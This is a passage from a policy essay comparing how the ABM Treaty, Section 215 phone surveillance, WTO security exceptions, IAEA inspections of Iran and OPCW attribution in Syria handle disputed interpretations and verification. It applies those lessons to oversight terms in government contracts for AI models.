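None of this persuaded the administration. A senator wrote in The New York Review of Books that Sofaer and Nunn had both relied on the secret negotiating record and that this had "resolved nothing". In 1987 Democrats added a requirement to the annual defence bill that Congress approve any reinterpretation. Republicans held up the bill, and Nunn vowed to block action on Robert Bork's Supreme Court nomination until they stopped. The Republicans gave way at the White House's request, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*. The Associated Press' *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for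 expanded ‘Star Wars’ testing* shows that in September the administration still wanted to move to the broad reading but had not yet done so.

The INF Treaty gave senators another opportunity because Reagan needed their votes for it. They demanded its entire negotiating record, which was so large that probably no senator ever reviewed it, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2012). The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 on the condition that the United States interpret it as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time, based on the text and on what the administration had officially told senators. A president who wanted a different reading would need the Senate's consent or a new law.

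The condition applied to the INF Treaty and left the dispute over the ABM Treaty unresolved. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993. Two years later, the Heritage Foundation's *Clinton's ABM Treaty Muddle* accused it of stretching the treaty in the other direction, to limit defences against shorter-range missiles that the drafters never meant to cover. A new government can also tighten a limit by reinterpreting it.

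The United States could also have left the treaty. Article XV let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". That clause was self-judging too, but a country that used it had to explain itself publicly and release the other side from the treaty's limits. Reinterpreting the treaty required neither. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the broad reading legally correct and added that, "as important", it would make research faster and more cost-effective. When the United States later wanted to build defences that the treaty clearly banned, it gave notice in 2001 and left in 2002.

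### When every phone record was "relevant"

The argument over the ABM Treaty took place largely in public, but for seven years hardly anyone outside the US government knew about its interpretation of the law on Americans' phone records.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what people said. At first the agency relied on the president's authority alone. In May 2006 it got approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance requests in secret and usually hears only the government. The court acted under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant to an authorized investigation".

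The government conceded that most people's calls have nothing to do with terrorism. It argued that the whole collection was still relevant because analysts could find a suspect's unknown contacts only by searching a complete set of records. This reasonably describes how the technique works, but it also means that more data becomes relevant as an agency gets better at searching it.

The court did impose rules. Before analysts searched for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. The analysts could then look up the number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and one step further. If each number had been in touch with 100 others and none overlapped, a single search could reach about a million people:

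100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100

Real contacts overlap a great deal, so the true figure would be lower.

On June 5, 2013, The Guardian published one of the surveillance court's orders, which the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. Twelve weeks later, a judge of the court wrote its first opinion explaining why she considered the programme legal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a federal watchdog with access to classified files, concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme. It reasoned that the records had no connection to a specific investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the law authorised the FBI, not the NSA, to obtain records. The board also could not identify any threat for which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

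The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and a federal appeals court in New York rejected the government's reading in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). Government lawyers had compared the programme to grand jury subpoenas, which can be very broad. They cited one that demanded two years of applications for money orders over $1,000 from a Western Union agent in Kansas City. The judges replied that even this subpoena had limits, such as a fixed period, while the phone companies had to hand over new records every day with no foreseeable end. The government hadn't named the investigation to which everyone's calls were relevant. In effect, the judges wrote, it was treating all counterterrorism as one huge investigation. By the same logic, it could have collected everyone's medical and financial records.

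The government also argued that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. But in 2010, members of Congress could read about the programme only in secure rooms, without their staff. In 2011, the House Intelligence Committee didn't pass the briefing paper to other House members. The judges refused to treat the renewals as consent, much as Nunn had refused to let the administration reinterpret the treaty the Senate approved in 1972.

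The Second Circuit suggested in a footnote that it may have reached a different conclusion from the surveillance court partly because it had heard both sides. Hearing only one side probably did contribute to the surveillance court's mistake, but it can't be the whole explanation. A district judge in the same lawsuit had also heard both sides and had agreed with the government's reading. The surveillance court itself renewed the programme in June 2014, a year after the leak, when the objections were well known (the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2014)). By then, a judge who rejected the reading would have been contradicting years of the court's own orders, so an opponent would probably have been most useful in 2006.

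The appeals court did not order the programme to stop. Section 215 was due to expire within weeks, and in June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under that section. The act also required the surveillance court to appoint outside advocates in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless the court finds this inappropriate. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, said the court still hears only the government in too many cases. In her view, a 2024 law made this worse by restricting the issues advocates may address and favouring former government staff for the job.

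Disclosure also still depends heavily on the government. In March 2026 the court renewed its approval of a different programme, Section 702, which collects foreigners' communications without a warrant. The court's opinion found "major compliance problems", according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden (2026). Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the administration then missed a legal deadline to declassify the opinion. On November 24, EPIC sued for its release. Congress is deciding whether to restore the programme's statutory basis while the public still can't read the court's findings.

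### Security as an exception to trade rules

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have a more explicit claim to interpret their own limits. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a self-judging clause, lets a country take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as a "war or other emergency in international relations".

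In 2016 Russia stopped Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from crossing directly into Russia by road or rail. The goods had to enter from Belarus, and some needed special permission. Ukraine complained to the WTO. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that this left the WTO panel nothing to decide, since only Russia could judge its own security. The United States, a third party in the case, agreed that the panel "lacks the authority to review" such a claim.

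The WTO panel in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) disagreed. It examined the parts of the clause separately and held that "which it considers" applies to some of them but not to others.

| Question | Who decides | What the panel looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or emergency? | The panel | Objective evidence |
| What are the country's essential security interests? | The country, in good faith | Enough explanation to show that they are genuine |
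| Do the measures protect those interests? | The country, in good faith | A connection that is not implausible |
| Are the measures necessary? | The country alone | Nothing |

A country also has to explain more when the supposed emergency looks less like a war. This stops it from relabelling an ordinary trade interest as a security interest.

Russia won the case. To avoid disclosing secrets, its representatives had described the emergency only as a "hypothetical" case of unrest in a neighbouring country. They then pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's own trade reports that discussed Crimea and the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The WTO panel called the explanation "minimally satisfactory", and it could confirm the emergency from United Nations resolutions and other countries' sanctions. The panel could rely on public documents, and its question was much easier than the one facing the A-12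 judges, who gave up on part of their case because the decisive facts were secret.

The panel's test is easy to apply, but it also allows a country to have commercial motives as long as its security explanation is plausible. Ukraine said that Russia was punishing it for a trade deal with the European Union. The panel accepted that this was part of the explanation, but thought the deal was connected to the emergency. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic study of the case, finds obvious commercial motives and questions whether Russia acted in good faith.

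The United States maintains that the whole clause is self-judging. It argues that security is a political matter and that no legal standard exists for judging what a country considers essential. The 1947 drafting record only partly supports this position. The American delegate warned that too wide an exception "would permit anything under the sun", and he assured Australia that the complaints procedure would still apply. But he also said that nobody could accuse a country of violating the charter if it acted within the exception, although a country harmed by the action could seek redress.

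A ruling is also effective only if the government is willing to follow it. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a post on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog, predicted that the United States would ignore a ruling against its steel and aluminium tariffs, which it had justified on security grounds. In December 2022, WTO panels ruled against those tariffs, and the United States refused to remove them.

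### What a contract can supply

The easiest practice for vendors and agencies to copy from the missile negotiators is putting a shared interpretation on the record. In January 1972 the American delegation asked whether the Soviets agreed that a ban on developing mobile defences would rule out launchers and radars that were not permanently fixed. In April the Soviets answered that there was a "general common understanding", and the exchange went into the record. The two sides recorded nothing as clear about lasers in space.

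A contract could include a list of worked examples in the same way. If both sides sign a statement that one search of purchased location data counts as "tracking" even when it names nobody, Carson's hostile lawyer loses his best argument. They need no outside judge or classified evidence to agree on such examples. This would also be more reliable than relying on OpenAI's claim that its contract freezes current law, because the examples would settle what the contract's own words mean. The parties could add a rule, similar to the Senate's, that only a signed amendment can change an agreed meaning.

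No list will cover every new technique, so the parties should also agree on what happens when an unlisted one appears. Statement D is a poor model for this. If a clause only promises talks, the agency can start using the technique before they end. If it forbids the technique until both sides agree, the vendor has a veto, so the Pentagon would probably accept it only for a narrow group of uses, such as searches of Americans' data.

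Nunn's leverage is much harder to reproduce. He could hold up money, treaties and a Supreme Court nomination, and the administration had no alternative to the Senate. A vendor has no comparable leverage because the Pentagon can buy from another company. Congress could use its budget power to defend a red line in a contract, provided it knew how the agency was interpreting the wording.

A contract can't rely on someone like Snowden to reveal how an agency interprets its limits. It could require the agency to give the vendor's cleared lawyers its written interpretation of each limit and tell them when an interpretation changes. An agency might accept this for location searches, since a memo on whether one search counts as tracking reveals little about any operation. It would resist when the interpretation itself would reveal a secret program. Anyone who read that all phone records were "relevant"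 would have guessed that the government was collecting them.

The parties can also write a standard of review into the contract, and the WTO panel's division is a useful model. The agency could make the final decision on whether a search was necessary, for example to find a hostage, while a reviewer decided whether the data covered Americans and whether the hostage explanation was plausible. Good faith alone would be too weak a test, because the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found the phone records programme illegal even though it believed that officials had run it in good faith.

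## Inspectors report and a board decides: the IAEA and Iran

A reviewer can't judge whether a government's explanation is plausible if all the evidence comes from that government. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, gathers much of its own evidence. Its inspectors determine the facts, and a separate board of governments decides whether those facts amount to a violation.

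### From the inspector to the Security Council

Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Each signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors check the declarations by counting, weighing and sampling. The Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, reports the results to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. If the Board finds non-compliance, the agency's statute requires it to tell the country to comply and to report the matter to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions but does not have to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a measure.

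The Board decides by a simple majority of the governments that vote for or against, so a country and its allies can be outvoted. That was impossible in the missile commissions.

The Board can make two different findings. The first, non-compliance, means that the country broke its obligations. A government that declares a new building late has broken a rule, even if inspectors then account for every gram of nuclear material inside. The second, under Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, is that the agency cannot verify that nobody diverted nuclear material to weapons. This finding depends on what the agency knows, so a country can receive it without doing anything wrong. If an earthquake buried a storeroom full of uranium, for example, inspectors couldn't verify its contents. The Board must report non-compliance. It can choose whether to report an inability to verify, but must first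 give the country a reasonable chance to reassure the Board.

In the location data example, non-compliance would mean that the agency breached its contract by using the model to trace people's movements. Under the second test, a reviewer would only have to find that nobody outside the agency could tell whether it had. A vendor that can't see its customer's prompts can't tell from the first day, but none of the published AI contract terms attaches any consequence to that.

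### The votes of 2005 and 2006

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. By November 2003 inspectors had established that Iran had hidden enrichment work for about 18 years. The Board didn't call this non-compliance for almost two more years, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and had persuaded it to suspend enrichment. In August 2005 Iran restarted a plant that prepares uranium for enrichment. On September 24 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions, but put off reporting Iran to the Security Council.

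Iran resumed enrichment research in January 2006, and on February 4 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. China and Russia voted in favor. The Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when Iran refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council suspended those sanctions under a 2015 deal, and they returned in 2025.

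### What the Board found in 2025

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a full assessment of the open questions about Iran. He delivered it on May 31, 2025, in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The IAEA's June 12 resolution gives the technical grounds.

Inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at places Iran had never declared. Grossi concluded that three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran kept leftover material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018 and then moved it somewhere unknown. Some uranium was also missing from the accounts of uranium metal experiments in the 1990s, and the agency couldn't tell whether it had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden. Iran had cleaned up sites before inspectors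 could examine them, and its explanations were not "technically credible". It had also stopped providing early designs of new facilities, although the agency considers it legally obliged to provide them.

The Board based its finding of non-compliance on Iran's failure to cooperate over the undeclared sites, not on the uranium that most worried other governments. Iran was rapidly building a stock enriched up to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. The Board noted its concern about this, but a safeguards agreement does not limit how far a country can enrich uranium.

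Iran had replied to Grossi's report on June 3 that there was no evidence of diversion, and pointed to its routine cooperation. The agency circulated the reply to all its members as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The Board found only that the agency couldn't rule out diversion. Iran's reply doesn't rebut that finding, because a lack of evidence doesn't rule diversion out, though it would be a reasonable defence against a charge of diversion.

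The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Diplomats told AFP that China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it (*UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). The Board made both findings and again put off reporting to the Security Council.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on June 22. Attacks on that scale must have taken far longer than a day to plan, so the vote can't have prompted them. But the timing made it easier for Iran to present the agency's work as preparation for war.

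### After the bombing

The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although Grossi insisted that nothing could suspend the safeguards agreement. In September he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled that agreement on November 20, after a Board resolution demanding information about its uranium, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The agency probably lost little, because Iran still hadn't delivered the written account of its bombed sites that it had promised in Cairo.

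In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would be inconsistent with its "essential security considerations". This argument resembles the security exception in trade law, but Grossi's position implies that the safeguards agreement has no such exception. His June report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), records the exchange. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28.

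Before the first attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. It had verified 432.9 kilograms and calculated the remaining 8 from earlier operating records. The total would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, so by mid-November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks. The agency can no longer say how much Iran has or where it is. Commercial satellite photographs showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

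Iran let inspectors into every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction at least once between June 2025 and February 2026, according to Newsday. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

Iran's ambassador says blaming his country for the gap reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The bombing caused the first interruption, and some of the damaged halls may be dangerous to enter. But the bombing is a weaker excuse for not supplying a written inventory, or for keeping inspectors away from sites that weren't bombed.

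Iran's better argument is that telling inspectors where the surviving uranium is may give its attackers a target if the location leaks. Grossi can protect the agency's files, but he can't promise that nobody will bomb the sites again. In November Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed the need for confidentiality, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

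The Board can apply the second test without deciding who is to blame, because the gap in the agency's knowledge is the same whoever caused it. This makes the finding hard to dispute. But it would be unfair to punish a country for this finding alone when someone else had bombed the evidence, so it is sensible that the Board can choose not to report it.

In June 2026 the IAEA Board restated both findings. It finally reported Iran to the Security Council on September 9.

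| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 24, 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Non-compliance |
| February 4, 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Report to the Security Council |
| June 12, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Non-compliance and inability to verify |
| November 20, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demand for information on uranium and bombed sites |
| June 10, 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Both findings restated |
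| September 9, 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Report to the Security Council |

Russia and China opposed the last resolution and can veto any new sanctions, so the report is unlikely to lead to action. At a Security Council meeting in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). At the Board's November meeting, the four Western powers behind the resolutions accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions permit. Until then, inaction favours Iran, because the finding stands but inspectors still can't see its uranium.

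### South Korea's 200 milligrams

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a government laboratory had secretly enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to roughly 10% on average and as much as 77%. Other scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 without declaring it.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then the Director General, called the failure to report these experiments a matter of "serious concern". The Board agreed that November in a statement by its chair, but noted the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation. It did not report the matter to the Security Council or find South Korea in non-compliance, a finding it made against Iran ten months later.

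Critics conclude that the Board protects America's friends and condemns its enemies, and they can also cite the votes on Iran. The Board had the main facts about Iran's secret enrichment in 2003 but acted only when the talks broke down. In January 2006 the US ambassador to India said publicly that a nuclear deal India wanted would fail in Congress if India didn't vote against Iran, and India voted with the United States. In 2026 the four sponsors told the Board that reporting non-compliance was mandatory, but their own statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), lists five meetings since June 2025 at which the Board had failed to report it.

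Defenders of the Board reply that the cases were very different. By the agency's standard, a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, more than a million times the 20 or so milligrams in South Korea's sample. Iran was building a plant for thousands of centrifuges and had misled inspectors for years. South Korea disclosed its own experiments, though only six months after a new agreement had given inspectors wider access and made discovery more likely.

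Differences in seriousness and cooperation are good reasons to treat Iran and South Korea differently, but they don't justify finding only Iran in non-compliance. The statute has no exception for small amounts of nuclear material or for countries that confess. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's inspections at the time, later argued that the Board should have found South Korea in non-compliance too. The Board could then have reported the case to the Security Council without asking for action.

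The reporting requirement may have made this harder. If the Board had used the word "non-compliance", the statute would have required it to report a cooperative ally to the Security Council over a fraction of a gram of uranium, so its members had a strong reason to choose another word. A contract that ended automatically after any violation would put the same pressure on a reviewer. If one careless search of location data would end 10,000 officials' access to their AI model, the reviewer would be tempted to call the search something other than "tracking".

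Politics seems to have affected what the Board called each case, and when, much more than it affected the measurements. Governments that opposed a finding against Iran mostly argued about its consequences or legal basis. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, as saying there was "no basis for referral". He also correctly noted that about a third of the Board had opposed the September resolution or withheld support, but abstaining doesn't amount to saying that Iran complied. Of the 26 governments that voted for or against, 23 supported the resolution.

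### A data centre that may not judge

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives its technical staff a smaller role. A network, planned to have more than 300 stations, monitors underground shocks, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive traces. The stations send their measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes them and distributes the raw data and the results to member states. The treaty leaves those states to make the final judgment about the nature of any event. The treaty has not entered into force, but most of the network is running.

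The staff do draw some conclusions. They calculate where and when an event happened and how strong it was, and they use standard criteria, such as depth, to screen out events that look natural. When North Korea tested a bomb in September 2017, the centre could tell its members within hours that a large shock had occurred at the test site. The governments had to decide whether to call it a nuclear explosion, which was easy because North Korea announced the test itself.

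This restraint mainly encourages participation, because governments that would never let an international official rule that they had broken a treaty can more easily accept a seismometer. Russia and China both host stations. The restraint also protects the data's credibility when people dispute what it means. In 2012 the Swedish physicist Lars-Erik De Geer argued, partly from the network's radioactivity measurements, that North Korea had carried out tiny secret tests two years earlier. Other scientists disagreed, but the centre had endorsed neither side, so the argument didn't damage its reputation.

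This drawback is greatest in unclear cases like these. A rich country can hire seismologists to reanalyse the signals, but a poor one has to trust an ally. The accused country can offer its own interpretation, and no official conclusion exists to contradict it. If the IAEA had worked this way in Iran, it would have reported uranium particles at Turquzabad and Iran's explanation for them, without telling the Board that the explanation wasn't technically credible. Many of the Board's 35 governments couldn't have worked that out themselves.

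The IAEA's arrangement lies between a data service and a court. Grossi can state that an explanation is inadequate or that he is unable to verify something, and the Board decides whether that is a breach. For AI disputes, this seems better than providing only data, because most people would need an expert to explain whether a list of prompts and risk scores shows that the queries followed the same individuals for a year. But an expert in log analysis has no special qualification to decide whether that counts as "surveillance" under the contract.

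### What gave the inspectors' reports weight

The inspectors' rights existed before anyone accused Iran. When the agency wanted to visit two places Iran hadn't declared in 2020, it could rely on the Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens access beyond declared facilities, and which Iran was then applying. Iran still refused for months. The Board passed a resolution in June, and inspectors reached the first site after an agreement in August, according to Crisis Group. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and inspectors have made no visits under it since. Having the right in advance didn't guarantee access, but it allowed the Board to record each refusal. An AI contract could give reviewers with security clearances a similar right to see logs within a fixed number of days. The A-12 case suggests that such a right would be much harder to negotiate after an accusation.

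The agency also uses standard methods, so a country can't easily claim that inspectors invented a test just for it. For example, the monthly check on highly enriched uranium comes from general guidelines. A classified deployment could allow standard methods fairly easily, because a rule that reviewers read a set number of flagged prompts each month from every vendor's model reveals nothing about an operation.

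Inspectors can choose and collect their own samples. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can identify uranium in single dust particles, which are very hard to remove completely. Sampling has both helped and hurt Iran. When inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium there in 2003, Iran said the uranium had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts. The agency compared the traces with samples from Pakistan, where the parts originated, and reported in 2005 that the results largely supported Iran's explanation.

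Choosing the sample matters even more with AI logs because violations may be very rare. In the earlier example, ten of a million prompts cross a red line, and the classifier flags about 1,000 prompts, including nearly all of the ten. One group of reviewers might receive 1,000 prompts that the agency picked at random from the million, while another might be allowed to choose any 100 of the flagged prompts.

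Chance that the first group sees a violation: 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%

Chance that the second group sees one: 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The second group reads a tenth as much as the first and is about 65 times as likely to find something. But someone with control of the system could delete a log entry without leaving a trace, which is harder to do when cleaning a building. The reviewers would therefore need a record that the people under review can't alter. A classified network could keep one without sending any prompts outside the network, but the customer would have to agree to this before the model was deployed there.

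The agency's reports also carry more weight because they are published. The Board released its 2025 resolution along with Grossi's reports, and anyone can compare Iran's reply with the charges. A government won't publish an analyst's prompts, but it could let reviewers publish the answer to the second test, in one sentence saying whether they were able to verify that no use had crossed a red line. Officials might worry that readers would take "unable" as a hint of a secret operation. A fixed schedule covering every deployment would reduce that risk, because the reviewers would issue a sentence each quarter whether or not anyone had raised an alarm.

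## When one member can block a finding: Syria and the Iran deal

The IAEA's Board could outvote Russia and China on Iran, but the Security Council, which received the Board's report, cannot, because both countries have a veto there. Governments have tried two ways around such vetoes. For chemical attacks in Syria, they moved the job of naming the attacker to an organisation without vetoes. In the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, they reversed the default, so that UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off.

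### Chlorine, but from whom?

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under Western pressure after a sarin attack near Damascus. By the next spring people were reporting chlorine attacks, and on April 29, 2014, the OPCW's Director-General announced a Fact-Finding Mission. Its job was to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons, but not to identify who had.

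That limit had a lot to do with the need for Syria's consent. According to the OPCW, the mission's legal basis includes Syria's acceptance, the Director-General's general authority, and decisions by the OPCW's Executive Council and the Security Council. President Bashar al-Assad's government would hardly have accepted a team that might name it as the attacker. The narrower question also suited the mission's methods. The mission splits its samples among laboratories that work independently of each other. They can identify sarin or traces of chlorine, but a soil sample doesn't show who released the gas.

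The mission has examined 74 alleged attacks and found that someone used or probably used chemical weapons in 20 of them. The chemical was chlorine in 14 cases, sarin in three and mustard agent in three. Witnesses often described helicopters, which only the government's side flew, so readers could usually work out who was responsible. But a diplomat who didn't want to draw that conclusion could reply that the OPCW hadn't accused anyone.

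### The mechanism that named names

In August 2015, with Russia's support, the Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify the people, groups or governments involved in attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or considered likely. The Mechanism blamed Syria's armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Islamic State group (ISIL) for attacks at Marea and Um-Housh. On October 26, 2017, it blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

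Naming Syria didn't stop the attacks. The mechanism first named it on August 24, 2016, and the OPCW later concluded that a Syrian helicopter had dropped chlorine on Kafr Zeita on October 1.

Russia rejected the findings against its ally Syria and, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*, demanded substantial reform of the investigations. One of its complaints was that nobody from the mechanism had visited Khan Shaykhun. This was a real gap, but the investigators stayed away because the area was dangerous.

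The mechanism's mandate was about to expire, so Russia could end it by blocking renewal and didn't have to win the argument. Russia vetoed a renewal on October 24, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report appeared, in a vote of 11 to 2 (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*). It vetoed another renewal on November 16 and a one-month extension the next day, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *UN Security Council Vetoes are Normalizing Chemical Warfare* (2017). The mechanism then closed.

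If the Council had created the mechanism without an end date, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close it, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that. But Russia might not have agreed to such a body in 2015.

### Moving the job to The Hague

No member of the OPCW has a veto. When its full membership, the Conference of the States Parties, can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, two-thirds of the countries voting for or against can decide it. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Britain and 11 other countries requested a special session in May 2018. Britain had an additional motive because it blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, that March.

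On June 27 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify the perpetrators in Syria. The motion needed two-thirds of the 106 votes, or 71, so it would have passed even if 11 supporters had switched sides. Opponents had proposed five amendments, and none won more than 23 votes, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

The legal argument was closer than the vote. Opponents said the Convention gave the staff no authority to assign blame. The OPCW decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), relied on the Conference's general power to oversee the treaty and cited an annex passage that asks inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report information about the "origin" of the weapons. Reading "origin" to include who used a weapon stretches the word somewhat. Still, the members adopted this reading openly, after opponents could object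 in debate, whereas the US government had its reading of "relevant" phone records approved in secret.

A British minister told Parliament that Russia, Iran, China and Syria tried to reverse the decision that November and lost heavily (Parallel Parliament, 2018). Russia compared the OPCW to a sinking ship (Newstalk, *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship*, 2018) but did not leave.

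### Reasonable grounds

The new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. Like the joint mechanism, it investigates only attacks that the Fact-Finding Mission has confirmed or considered likely. It names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds", which the OPCW (2020) defines as having enough reliable information, consistent with the other evidence, for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that someone was involved.

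The International Criminal Court uses similar words for issuing an arrest warrant, but it requires much stronger proof for a conviction. In the earlier formula, this is a fairly low threshold. It makes sense for a team that can't punish anyone and passes its findings to governments and prosecutors. But in its first report, the team went further than the standard required and called its conclusions the only ones it could reasonably reach from the evidence as a whole.

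| Report | Attack | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 | Syria's air force dropped sarin twice and chlorine once |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | A Syrian military helicopter dropped chlorine |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | A Syrian military helicopter dropped gas cylinders on homes, killing 43 people |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | ISIL fired mustard agent shells |
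| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | A Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine, injuring at least 35 people |

The Marea report is weak evidence against the charge that the team existed to condemn Assad. The OPCW (2024) concluded that only ISIL had the means, motive and capability for that attack. But no government was going to defend ISIL, so the finding posed no political risk to the team.

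Officially, the team only establishes facts, and the members decide whether a country has broken the treaty. They have very little to interpret when the charge is a chemical attack, because the Convention forbids using chemical weapons under any circumstances. If Syria's air force dropped sarin, Syria broke the treaty. With the same division of labour, members would have much more to interpret in a dispute over what counts as "tracking".

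Assad's government kept the team out of the country and dismissed its report on Saraqib as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*. The investigators couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and worked from munition fragments, laboratory results, satellite images, and witnesses they could reach elsewhere. Those witnesses were unlikely to be Assad's supporters, which is a fair criticism of the evidence. But if refusing access had been enough to block a finding, Syria could have prevented every report.

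Assad fled the country on December 8, 2024, and the new government gave the team full access for the first time. For its Kafr Zeita report, the team reviewed more than 15,600 files, including Syrian documents, and 53 witness statements. It found nothing concrete to support the old government's account, according to the OPCW (2026). This is some evidence that the earlier investigations were broadly right, although Syria's new leaders had fought Assad and had no reason to protect him.

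### Taking away a vote

After the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and any remaining weapons, and to clear up the gaps in its original declaration. In October the Director-General reported that Syria had done none of this. On April 21, 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. The decision, the OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), left all of Syria's obligations in place.

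The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to DW. Abstentions don't count toward the two-thirds, and here that mattered a great deal:

Share of votes cast for or against: 87 ÷ 102 ≈ 85%

Share if everyone who abstained had voted no: 87 ÷ 136 ≈ 64%

The suspension passed partly because 34 governments abstained. According to United Nations records, Russia told the Security Council that the suspension violated a long-standing practice of consensus and hurt the OPCW's credibility.

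Losing one vote among 193 members is a mild punishment for gassing people. It didn't make Assad disclose his weapons, and inspectors learned much more after he fell. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The OPCW (2026) also reported that month that inspectors had verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria declared, but this could not show that the list was complete.

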